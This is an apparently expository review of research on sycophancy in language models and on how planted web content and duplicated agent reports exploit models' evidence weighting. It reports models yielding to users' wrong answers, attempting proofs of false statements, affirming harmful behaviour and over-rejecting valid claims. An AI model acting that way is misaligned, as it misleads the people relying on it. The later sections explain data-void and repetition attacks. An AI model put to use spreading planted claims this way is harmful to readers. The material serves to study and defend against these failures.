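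Models can also give up an answer that still has good support. In one example from *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), the model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if no candidate has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both. When the user withdraws B's priority, B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. Several models correctly changed their answer when a withdrawal required it but were less accurate when the answer should have stayed the same. They seem to abandon a conclusion when one reason for it is withdrawn, even if another reason still supports it. Reasoning before answering narrowed this gap in accuracy in many models but did not reliably close it.

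## The user's word and sycophancy

A user who withdraws a candidate's priority gives the model new information. Models also often change their answers when a user only says "I don't think that's right", which gives them much less. Researchers call this sycophancy, though they disagree about what the word covers. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) cites a study in which experts' agreement about the boundaries of sycophancy scored 0.184, where 1 is perfect agreement.

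Many experiments count how often a model changes its answer after a user disagrees. This count would be a fair measure of sycophancy only if a user's opinion should never change an answer. A model is sycophantic when it moves further toward the user's view than the user's word justifies as evidence.

### When yielding to a user is rational

People are usually more likely to say something if it is true than if it is false, so their assertions carry information. A Bayesian moves toward a claim when someone's assertion of it is informative, so a model's movement toward a user's view does not by itself show sycophancy. However, the link between what people say and what is true is much stronger for some assertions than for others.

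If a user says they have had a headache for three days, the model should accept the report almost completely. Nobody else can observe the headache, and people rarely invent one when they ask for advice. If 5% of users have such a headache, 30% of those mention it, and 0.1% of the others claim to have one, the likelihood ratio is 300, and the report raises the probability of a headache from 5% to 94%. The user's explanation of the headache deserves less weight. If they add that it must come from a brain tumour, they have no private access to the cause, and many people without a tumour have the same fear.

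A statement about one's own beliefs is also a private report. If a user says they believe something false, the model should reject the belief but accept that the user holds it. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* notes that in earlier work even capable models often failed to acknowledge such beliefs, and so gave the user's word too little weight. It tested nine models with 18 ways of expressing a belief and found that the problem was much smaller or absent with some wordings.

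A guess at trivia is weaker evidence. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 80% and the others about 6.7% each. A user who is right about such questions 40% of the time guesses one of the others. The guess doubles that option's odds relative to each other option, so its probability should rise to 12.5% and the probability of the model's own answer should fall to 75%. The model should therefore keep its answer. If it had started with 30% on its top option and 23.3% on each of the others, the same guess should have changed its answer.

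The first premise can fail completely when a user repeats an objection without a new reason. If users who are wrong repeat themselves as often as users who are right, the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the model's estimate. Persistence may carry a little information. For example, if users repeat 90% of their correct objections and 60% of their mistaken ones, the ratio is 1.5. But a model that treated each repetition as a new opinion would greatly overestimate the chance that the user is right. In the trivia example, five statements of the same guess would raise the probability of the user's option from 6.7% to 70%. If persistence is uninformative, it should rise only to 12.5%.

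### The same belief from nobody, a stranger and the user

How often a user is right is usually unknown, so Atwell and colleagues compare the user with another person who holds the same belief. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome in three versions of a prompt:

- Nobody expresses an opinion. The prompt states a piece of evidence as known.
- A third person, identified only by a common first name, believes in the outcome because of that evidence.
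- The user believes in the outcome for the same reason, in a sentence that begins "I believe".

The outcomes come from three tasks. In one, the model reads part of a conversation and predicts how it will end, for example whether a negotiation will lead to a deal. In another, it judges whether an action is moral. The action might be skipping a friend's wedding because it is too far away, and the evidence might be that the guest supports three children and cannot take more days off work. In the third, the model judges whether behaviour is socially acceptable, and the evidence is the country where it takes place.

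The user effect is the log-odds shift between the last two versions:

user effect = log-odds when the user believes it − log-odds when a third person believes it

The table gives the average shifts over the three tasks. For the first two columns of results, the model stated one probability for each prompt. For the last, the researchers sampled five answers.

| Model | From nobody to a third person | From a third person to the user | User effect with five samples |
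|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

All the user effects are statistically significant, but they differ greatly in size. If an outcome has a 50% probability, replacing the third person with the user would raise it to 65% in Llama 3.2 3B and to about 52% in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The size of the effect also depends on the readout. In Llama 3.2 1B, it falls from 1.16 to 0.35 with five samples.

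The comparison with the third-person version most changes how we interpret the result for GPT-4o mini. The model's log-odds moved by 0.40 between the version with no opinion and the version with the user's opinion. Without the third-person version, an experimenter might call that whole shift sycophancy, but only about a fifth of it depended on the opinion being the user's.

In a smaller test on Llama 3.2 3B, stronger wording increased the user effect from 0.59, when the believer "thinks" something, to 0.86, when they are "pretty sure". A sure person may know more than an unsure one, but each version uses the same wording for the user and the third person.

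The effect of adding a third person's opinion is harder to interpret than the user effect, because adding that opinion also changes how the prompt presents the evidence. The version without an opinion tells the model to suppose that the evidence is true, while the other versions mention it only as somebody's reason. A model could reasonably be less certain of the evidence in those versions, which might explain why the two Llama models moved slightly away from the third person's view.

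### How sycophancy can reduce a model's error

Atwell and colleagues also test whether the user's opinion moves a model toward or away from its own Bayesian answer, which they calculate from the prior and likelihoods it gives. Suppose these figures imply a probability of 80%, but the model's answer is 65%. If the user's opinion raises that to 75%, the error falls from 15 points to 5, but only because the model gave too little weight to the evidence and too much to the user's opinion, and the two mistakes partly cancelled. If the model had started at 90%, the same ten-point increase would have taken it to 100% and doubled its error.

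The researchers selected cases in which the user's opinion raised the model's probability. Where Llama 3.2 3B had already updated too much, its typical error rose by 21 percentage points, and where it had updated too little, the error fell by 9. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corresponding changes were a rise of 3 points and a fall of 9. Selecting these cases makes some of the effect inevitable, because raising a probability that is already too high must increase the error. Over all cases, the change in error for the six models ranged from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 6, so a test of overall error could easily miss the user's influence.

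This measure of error is also stricter than the user effect. The Bayesian answer includes the evidence but not the user's opinion, so a model that correctly treated an informed user's opinion as additional evidence would appear to make an error. The user effect avoids this problem by allowing the user's opinion as much weight as a third person's.

### Is a stranger a fair comparison?

The user effect measures sycophancy only if the user and the third person are equally reliable, and they may not be. Someone who pastes half of a negotiation into a prompt may have taken part in it, whereas the third person is identified only by a first name. If the third person's opinion were uninformative and the user were right 65% of the time about a yes-or-no outcome, a user effect of 0.62 would be correct.

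The comparison could also underestimate the user effect. Atwell and colleagues point out that a user who mentions only one person's opinion may be hinting that they agree with it. The effect measured in the third-person version would then include some sycophancy, which would be wrongly subtracted from the user effect.

However, different knowledge cannot justify all the results. The models saw the same kinds of prompt, so the correct difference between a user and a stranger was the same for each model. The difference was 0.62 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so either Llama gives the user too much extra weight or Haiku gives them too little, though the comparison alone cannot show which.

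Other experiments hold more about the believer constant. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven open models, most with about 7 billion parameters, exam questions along with a statement that someone believed a wrong answer. The statements described the believer's expertise in the same terms but used either "I believe" or "they believe". On average, the models agreed with the wrong answer 13.6% more when the statement was in the first person. Because the stated expertise was the same, a difference in knowledge between the user and the other person is a less likely explanation.

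*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared "I believe" with "the user believes", two phrases that attribute the belief to the same person. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to debatable claims, and two of those models graded the replies for agreement, flattery and similar behaviour. Replies to "I believe" received slightly higher grades. Some of the effect of "I believe" therefore seems to come from addressing the person who holds the belief, which is not evidence that the belief is true.

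A more direct control would state how often each person is right. If the prompt said that the user and the stranger were each right 70% of the time, and the model accepted this, any remaining difference in how it weighted their claims would be an error.

### Knowing the answer and resisting pressure

A model can keep its answer because it barely responds to the user or because it was very sure to begin with. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separate these in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question has a right answer and one plausible wrong answer. The researchers measure how strongly the model prefers the right one:

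margin = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

They then add a sentence supporting the wrong answer and measure the margin again. The model's answer flips when the shift toward the wrong answer is larger than the original margin. A model with a margin of 3 that shifts by 2 keeps its answer, while a model with a margin of 1 that shifts by 1.5 changes it. A flip rate would rank the first model as more resistant, although the user's opinion shifted it more. In this design, the shift measures how much weight the model gives the user's opinion, and the original margin measures the model's prior knowledge.

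The researchers kept only questions on which a model preferred the right answer without pressure and could also produce it unprompted at least once in 20 attempts. The flip rate rose with the user's confidence in the wrong answer, from 17% when the user was very unsure to 24%, 34%, and then 47% when the user was very sure. The rate was 33% for prompts that offered money for the wrong answer and under 1% for prompts that mentioned the user's role, such as child or professor, without supporting an answer.

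It is reasonable for the user's certainty to matter, because people tend to be right more often when they are sure. But the "very unsure" user still flipped one answer in six, on questions the models mostly knew well. On the median question, a model answered correctly in 19 of 20 unprompted attempts.

Larger instruction-tuned models resisted pressure better, mainly because they preferred the right answer more strongly. De Marez and colleagues compared the smallest and largest of these models in each family and found that the typical margin in favor of the right answer was 7.7 higher in the larger model, while the push was only 1.4 smaller. These figures come from raw token probabilities, which can exaggerate log-odds, but they suggest that most of the improvement would disappear on questions the larger model could not answer correctly even without pressure.

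Knowledge can vary between languages as well as between models. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) sorts each trial by whether the model was right without pressure and whether it kept its answer under pressure. It counts a case as true sycophancy only if the model first gave the right answer and then abandoned it. A model that changes its answer more often in one language may know less in that language, in which case it should give the user's suggestion more weight.

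*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) takes a similar approach to advice on social situations, where there may be no right answer. It keeps the user's situation the same and varies only the social cues, to separate a model's usual level of agreement from its response to a cue. Requests for validation and emotional pressure often increased agreement, while prompts that presented the opposing view tended to reduce it.

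A single measure of sycophancy may combine several processes. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations. A classifier that saw only the model's text identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but a simple classifier using the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly at every layer from the fourteenth onward. Each kind responded most strongly to different inputs, so the second classifier may have partly detected differences between the situations.

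### Claimed expertise

If models weighed a user's opinion as evidence, an expert's opinion should count for more than a beginner's. Wang and colleagues tested this by having the user introduce themselves as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert before giving a wrong answer to an exam question. When the user mentioned no expertise, the models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. But the level of expertise changed the agreement rate by at most 4.4% in any model.

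Even a suspicious reader should give considerably more weight to a user who claims expertise than to a beginner, although anyone can type such a claim. Suppose that real experts are right 90% of the time and beginners 30%, and that only half of the people who claim expertise have it, while the rest are no better than beginners. A self-described expert is then right 60% of the time. With four options, their answer has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, compared with 1.3 for a beginner's.

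Wang and colleagues suggest that the models do not represent the user's expertise internally. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average internal activity for the three levels of expertise had similarity scores of 0.90 to 0.997 out of 1. However, they measured this in the last layer, where activity mostly reflects the coming answer. If expertise does not affect the answer, activity there will look similar even if an earlier layer represented the difference.

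The result also holds for more recent and larger open models. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B, about 42,000 factual questions, each with a short answer that was either right or wrong. They added a right or wrong suggestion from the user and varied how the user expressed it. The models' accuracy differed by at most 2 percentage points depending on whether the user claimed relevant expertise, claimed unrelated expertise or admitted having none. Telling the model not to let the user down also made little difference.

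Attributing the same wrong answer to an outside expert lowered accuracy by 16 points, although a user can invent an expert as easily as qualifications of their own. The models therefore seem to respond to who the sentence says holds the opinion, rather than to a general estimate of how reliable the claim is.

The largest effect came from the wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it reduced accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. Seo and colleagues describe this as the strongest driver of sycophancy, but a simpler explanation is that X is the literal answer to the question, because the user has just said what "we" think. A model that replies with X may have understood the prompt correctly without believing that X is true.

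How certain the user sounds has less consistent effects. Seo and colleagues found that unsure users had the least influence, which fits the results of De Marez and colleagues. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that accept images as well as text and found that plainly stating the wrong answer worked best. This changed 57.9% of answers, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority and 39.8% for an appeal to what other people think. In the models' written reasoning, statements of belief had less influence than any of these, and statements of conviction had the least. This may be because "I am convinced" marks a claim as one person's opinion, while a plain statement sounds like a fact. But Dubois and colleagues found the reverse order on debatable claims, so the effect of certainty probably depends on the type of question and on how the researchers score the reply.

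### A statement against a question

Dubois and colleagues designed their study mainly to compare statements with questions. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. One was whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. They then turned each question into ten statements with the same content. The graders scored each reply from 0 to 15 for sycophancy. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored about 3.6 points higher (24% of the scale).

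Part of this difference follows from the scoring. A neutral question contains no opinion, so a reply can hardly agree with the user too much or avoid disagreeing with them. The topics also have no clear right answers, so the scores cannot show whether the agreement was mistaken. The study does show that the form of the prompt strongly affects how critical the reply is.

Turning the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model did the rewriting, so that the answering model never saw the original statement. This is a good remedy for a trivia guess, where the user's opinion matters little, but it would be a bad one for a private symptom, because a model cannot answer the question "Have I had a headache for three days?" A rewriting step should therefore remove the user's opinions about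 public facts and keep what only the user can know.

GPT-4o had the highest sycophancy scores of the three models and GPT-5 the lowest, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in between. Replies about hobbies and relationships scored higher than replies about medicine and mental health. All three models are older than the latest commercial ones.

### A rebuttal against a side-by-side comparison

A user's reasons are evidence that the model can check, and it should judge them the same way no matter who presents them. Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested this in *Challenging the Evaluator* by presenting the same argument in two ways.

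They first collected written answers to multiple-choice questions from eight models, then paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model, the challenger. The first model was right in about half of the pairs, and the challenger was right in the rest. In the conversational version, the first model received the challenger's full reasoning as the user's next message. In the other version, it saw both answers in one prompt and was asked to choose the more accurate one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the challenger's answer.

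| Model | Model was right: rebuttal | Model was right: side by side | Model was wrong: rebuttal | Model was wrong: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5 | 22.3 | 45.6 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5 | 13.4 | 49.0 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8 | 16.3 | 48.1 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5 | 56.1 | 80.3 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8 | 35.7 | 46.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3 | 43.4 | 91.6 | 69.7 |
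| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6 | 25.7 | 80.6 | 55.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7 | 35.5 | 89.1 | 71.3 |

Seven of the eight models adopted the argument more often when it came from the user, the three Llama models by a wide margin. GPT-4o mini adopted it less often when it came from the user. The argument was the same in both versions, so its quality cannot explain the difference.

The user's decision to object could partly explain why models respond differently to a rebuttal than to a side-by-side comparison. People object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. If users challenge 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a challenge triples the odds that the answer is wrong. A model that was 80% sure should then be only 57% sure, even before it reads the argument. A side-by-side comparison provides no such signal. But if the models were using this signal well, their final answers should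 have been more accurate after a rebuttal than after a side-by-side comparison, and they were not. Assuming that exactly half of the first answers were right, accuracy rose from 50% to about 61% after a rebuttal and to about 62% after a side-by-side comparison.

The models did respond to the quality of the argument. Kim and Khashabi had another model score both arguments in 319 of the rebuttals on a 25-point scale. When a model changed its answer, the challenger's argument had scored 0.9 points higher on average. When it kept its answer, its own argument had scored 2.6 points higher. The scores varied by about 7 points within each group, so quality only roughly predicted whether a model would change its answer.

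Tone had a larger effect than reasoning. When the researchers presented the challenger's answer without any reasons, models adopted it 24.1% of the time if the user neutrally asked them to assess it, and 84.5% of the time if the user said "The answer should be C." Adding the full reasoning to the neutral request raised the rate only to 56.1%. The blunt statement made the models give up 75.7% of their right answers.

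The prompts may exaggerate this result in two ways. The neutral request included an instruction to consider the model's earlier analysis as well, but the blunt version did not. A model could also take "The answer should be C" as an instruction about what to write, as the small models tested by Guo and colleagues sometimes did with a malicious hint. Asking the question again in a new conversation, without the user's message, would show whether the model had followed an instruction or become convinced. This would work only if the model kept some record of its revised belief. A simpler test is to tell the model that the user's remark is an opinion, not an instruction.

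### Pressure over several turns

When a user objects several times in a conversation, a model that weighed evidence correctly would move toward the user's position after the first objection, barely move if the user only repeated it, and move again if the user gave a new and independent reason. An experiment therefore needs to measure the shift after every turn, because a flip rate at the end of the conversation cannot distinguish one large justified shift from five small unjustified ones.

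Some evidence, including the two-message tests by Kawada and Kellis, suggests that models discount repetition. Repeating a claim does not always make a model more sycophantic. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Mistral-Small-4 was the most sycophantic of the five models under both single and repeated pressure, but the average sycophancy rate in its written reasoning was slightly lower under repeated pressure (56.7%) than under single pressure (61.4%).

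Across the five models, an appeal to authority was more effective than an appeal to other people's opinions in a single message, but less effective when the pressure was repeated over several messages. This may be because several messages about what other people think can sound like reports from several people, while repeated appeals to one authority still refer to only one. If so, the models' response would be partly sensible, provided the other people had reached their opinions independently.

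In a conversation, the model's own replies also become part of the prompt. Gemma 3 12B was more confident in its first answer when that answer was visible. The same tendency could help a model resist an early objection, but it could also make an early concession hard to reverse, because the prompt would then include the model's agreement with the user. Hiding the model's replies but not the user's messages, as in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, would show how much of the effect comes from the user.

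### Assumptions built into a question

A user can also influence a model without stating an opinion. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health conversations with AI systems, contrasts two ways of asking about treatment. A patient can ask what the best drug for a condition is, or whether a particular drug will work. The second question suggests an answer that the patient may want to hear. This is harmless if the drug is suitable, but when people reviewed such questions for the study, they found that a high percentage asked about potentially inappropriate treatments.

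Some assumptions are harder to notice because the user never states them. "How much of this drug should I take for my condition?" takes for granted that the drug treats the condition. The model has no explicit claim to agree or disagree with, and a direct answer silently accepts the assumption. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) explain such failures as accommodation. In conversation, people usually accept what a speaker takes for granted so that the conversation can continue. Models do this too, but don't check carefully enough whether the assumption is true.

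Accommodating a user's assumptions is often reasonable. If a user asks how to treat their daughter's cough, the model should accept that they have a daughter, just as it should accept their report of a private symptom. It doesn't have the same reason to accept an assumption that a drug treats a condition, because the user's question is weak evidence about pharmacology and the model may have better information. The same sentence can contain both kinds of assumption, so a model has to weigh them separately.

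Mathematics provides a clear test of sycophancy because a request to prove a statement implies that the statement is true. *BrokenMath* (Petrov and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models false statements and asked for proofs. According to the summary in *It agrees because you pushed back*, GPT-5, the strongest of the ten, still tried to prove the false statement in 29% of cases. The model had everything it needed to check the statement, so it had no reason to defer to any private knowledge the user might have.

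Experiments that compare a prompt containing "I believe" with a neutral version will miss these failures, because the assumption appears in both. Rewriting a statement as a question may not help. "This drug works for me, so what dose should I take?" could become "What dose of this drug should I take?", which removes the user's opinion but keeps the assumption that the drug works. Removing that assumption requires asking whether the drug works.

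Personal conflicts involve both private facts and contestable judgments. When a user describes an argument with a friend, the model has no other source for what happened, and the account may be one-sided. Stanford University (2026) reports on a study in *Science* in which models giving personal advice were far more agreeable than people were, affirming the user's behaviour even when it was harmful or illegal. Accepting the user's account of events does not explain this, because the account itself described the harmful behaviour. The users became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, yet they still preferred the agreeable models.

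### When less agreement is not an improvement

Most sycophancy scores treat zero as the best result. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, points out that such a scale can record a model becoming less sycophantic but not a model moving against the user's suggestion. If a model should move from 6.7% to 12.5% after a user's guess, staying at 6.7% is a small error, and dropping to 3% because of the guess is another. A scale that stops at zero would give both a perfect score.

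The same problem affects comparisons between models. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and found that larger and instruction-tuned models tended to follow a belief stated in the prompt less than smaller and untuned ones did. Whether this is an improvement depends on which beliefs they follow less. Seo and colleagues found that larger models were better at resisting a user's wrong suggestions. But when a model's first answer was wrong and the user then repeated it or suggested another wrong answer, larger models were not consistently better at finding the right answer.

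Some models are too sceptical of correct claims. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), a version of Claude Haiku rejected 60% of the valid causal links in one part of the test. In another part, GPT-5.2 scored 55 points lower than the much older GPT-4 Turbo, mainly because it failed to commit to an answer rather than because it invented facts. A different prompting method made the models more useful and safer without retraining, which suggests that much of the problem was how they answered under pressure rather than missing knowledge.

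## How the weights can be exploited

Anyone who knows what a model gives too much weight to can exploit this to change the answers it gives other people. They can do so without access to the conversation by putting text where the model will read it, such as on a web page that its search tool fetches.

The features of a claim or its source that could bear on belief, such as a title or the number of times the claim appears, are called cues. A model is manipulable through a cue when three conditions hold:

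- someone can supply the cue cheaply, whether or not the claim is true
- the model credits the cue beyond what it shows about the truth
- nothing else in the input offsets it

An ordinary error may not meet the first condition. If a model recalls the wrong opening date for the museum, for example, nobody chose that date. Sycophancy means giving too much weight to what the user says, and a third party can exploit it by persuading users to include a false claim in their questions.

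A cue that is easy to fake tends to lose its value as evidence. For example, a description of the method no longer helps distinguish careful sources from careless ones once both include it equally often. A weight that was right when a developer trained the model can therefore become too high even though the model hasn't changed.

### Repetition, titles and technical style

Repeating a claim across many web pages is very easy. A Moscow-based network called Pravda runs about 150 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network writes nothing original and collects its material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A large number of pages can therefore come from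 a few sources. In laboratory tests, many models give such copies extra weight.

The museum example shows that a few copies can be enough to change a model's answer. Suppose a blog that is right about such dates 40% of the time gives 1958, and two other sites copy it. The local newspaper, which is right 70% of the time, gives 1962. The correct factors are still 2 for 1958 and 7 for 1962, so 1962 is the better answer. A model that counts the three pages as independent uses a factor of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, for 1958. From an even prior, it then gives 1958 a probability of 47% and 1962 only 41%. Six such pages would have a combined factor of 64, enough to outweigh even a source that is right 95% of the time.

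Discounting copies gives only partial protection. If each extra copy adds a quarter of the original log-odds shift, three copies no longer outweigh the newspaper, but nine do. Complete protection requires a limit on the total shift from all copies.

A professional title is just as easy to fake when the reader can't check it, and several models defer heavily to a physician or professor whom the prompt merely mentions. A known name may also influence a model more than good writing does. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand bias in AI search, found that rewriting a page barely moved it in the assistants' rankings, but the results suggest that signing it with a known brand would. That would be impersonation, which propagandists already use. When researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed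 the story to the magazine *Le Point*. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) explains that the magazine never published the story, which came from a video imitating the magazine. A reader can check such an attribution by looking for the story on the magazine's own site.

Technical style is also easy to produce, since a language model can add a method and a margin of error to any claim in seconds, but its effect is less consistent. Impossible statistics increased a source's influence in some workplace scenarios but hardly at all in others, and unsuitable jargon had little effect. A model that has a relevant calculation available can also offset a false statistic by checking it, but it can't check a title this way.

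### When nothing offsets the cue

The third condition often decides the outcome. In the master's thesis *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (University of Waterloo, 2026), Amirshahi gave six models health questions along with helpful or misleading documents. Helpful documents raised the models' accuracy nearly to its maximum, while misleading documents written from scratch could reduce it almost to zero. A single helpful document among misleading ones improved accuracy substantially.

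Documents written for the test consistently did more damage than harmful pages already on the web, so an audit that uses only existing misinformation may underestimate what a deliberate attempt could achieve. The documents affected the models' answers less on questions about COVID-19 than on other health questions, possibly because the training data included more about COVID-19, which would give the models more prior knowledge to counter the documents.

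An attacker does best where no helpful document exists. Researchers call a topic with little or no reliable coverage a data void. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) set up 56 such topics, published one page for each and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page appeared in 31% of responses, and in 42% when it was on a site with medium or high visibility. When the page appeared, the model nearly always used its content and linked to it. Only 27% of the responses that used the content included a warning, so about 22% of all responses passed it on without one. Sceptically worded questions reduced the success rate only slightly, and the study found no evidence of a large difference between the models.

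These figures count appearances, and a page can appear in an answer without the model giving it too much weight. If the blog is the only source on the museum, 1958 has a probability of 40% and each of the other years has 20%, so 1958 is the best guess, but the model would be wrong to state it as settled. A careful reader should also trust the blog less than an ordinary source that is right 40% of the time, because people who want to plant a claim look for topics that nobody else covers.

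In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how easily the weights can be exploited. He declared on his own website that he was a champion among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, and within 24 hours ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic's Claude did not, though it may have been slower to find the page. According to a later Google summary, no prominent technology journalist was known for competitive hot dog eating.

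Companies have a commercial reason to do the same. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes a study of requests for the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. A search engine would have shown users whose website it was, which reveals a motive that should reduce the weight of the claim.

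*GEOHunter* (2026) traced a larger operation in China, where companies pay a network of accounts to publish product recommendations on platforms that AI assistants search. All nine assistants in the study cited the network's articles, which made up between 4.5% and 20% of the pages cited, depending on how strictly the researchers attributed articles to the network. A paid recommendation may still be accurate, so this range doesn't measure how often the network misleads people.

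### How often chatbots repeat planted claims

Estimates of how often chatbots repeat false claims from the Pravda network differ widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten chatbots did so in 33% of their answers. It took this as a sign that the network was "grooming" language models by filling the web with text for them to learn from or retrieve.

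Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute the rate and the explanation. On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, repeating each from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site, usually with some caution about the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, choosing obscure ones, and counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation.

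Obscure prompts cannot explain the whole gap. Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report, and they produced 160 of the responses. Even if all 21 failures had occurred on those five, their failure rate would be only 13%. The scoring and the choice of chatbots probably account for much of the rest. Thirteen prompts is also a small sample, even when each is repeated, and a different selection could give a different rate.

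The strongest evidence for data voids in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* is that all 34 references to Pravda sites came from prompts about narrow claims, and none from prompts about claims that large news organisations had already debunked. If the network had changed what the models learned in training, its influence would probably be broader. But a network that deliberately fills a data void would produce the same pattern, so the result is better evidence of how planted claims reach an answer than of whether anyone planted them.

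NewsGuard also runs a regular audit of false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported a false information rate of 35% for August 2025, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported more than 28% for January 2026. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR ran a test using 15 claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked two questions about each claim, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true.

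| Test | Chatbots | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | Claims from the Pravda network | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 prompts, 416 responses | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 | False claims in the news | 35% repeated the claim |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | 10 false claims in the news | Over 28% repeated the claim |
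| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 | 30 questions, 180 responses | 7% never challenged the claim, about 25% did not clearly debunk it |

In the last row, the failure rate more than triples if muddled answers count as failures. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports 12 complete failures in 180 responses. Roughly another 33 responses were muddled, like Meta AI's answer about the soldiers, which didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could not confirm the numbers.

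Ordinary search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages, more often than the chatbots. Both criteria were lenient, since a single accurate link or late caveat was enough to avoid a complete failure. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links below them.

The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated 10% of the false claims, Gemini 17% and Perplexity almost half. Yet *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), which tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims, found that Perplexity cited the most credible sources of the four. The results may differ because the tests used different claims, but an assistant can also find good sources and still give bad ones too much weight.

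These rates all describe what happens when someone asks about a false claim that the auditors selected, so they don't apply to ordinary use. Google objected to NPR's test, arguing that such questions are rare. Estimating how many people receive a planted claim would require knowing how often users ask about one.

### Agents that repeat one another

Some systems send a task to several AI agents and combine their reports. If all the agents read the same planted page, the system itself duplicates the page's claim. If four agents each reported the blog's date for the museum and the system counted their reports as independent, it would multiply the odds of 1958 by 16.

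Bara calls such a report an epistemic Sybil, after attacks in which one participant in a network poses as many. Formally, a new report Z is an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the truth θ to the existing reports R, or I(θ; Z | R) = 0. Its wording and argument can still be completely new. The definition doesn't require bad intent, because honest agents that summarise the same document produce the same effect.

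Bara had a small Claude model read memos about invented companies and estimate each company's revenue. A formula that treated the estimates as independent then combined them into a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. With one report, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, it did so only 26% of the time, because the extra reports made the range much narrower but barely improved the estimate. The number of reports alone did not cause the drop, since 16 reports on 16 independent memos gave 93%, compared with 40% for 16 reports on one memo.

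Reading the same memo again helped little because the agents shared a model and tended to make the same mistakes. Bara measured a correlation of 0.72 between their reading errors. Under the formula for estimates with normally distributed errors, 32 reports on one memo would be equivalent to about 2.9 independent reports if the reading errors were unrelated. With the measured correlation, they are equivalent to about 1.2.

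In this experiment, a formula combined the reports, and no agent read another agent's work. The experiment therefore shows the harm from counting reports as independent, but not how often a language model in charge of other agents would make that mistake.

A system could try to detect copies by grouping reports with similar wording. In Bara, changing only the style of four reports' explanations changed the number of groups found by 1.4 on average, while raising the true number of sources from one to four changed it by only 0.04. The styles were artificial templates, so ordinary reports may be easier to sort, but an attacker can choose any wording. A group of agents has a better option than an ordinary reader of the web, because the system can record which documents each agent opened. That record would show that four agents had read the same blog, but not that two websites had copied the same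 press release.

### The cost of defence

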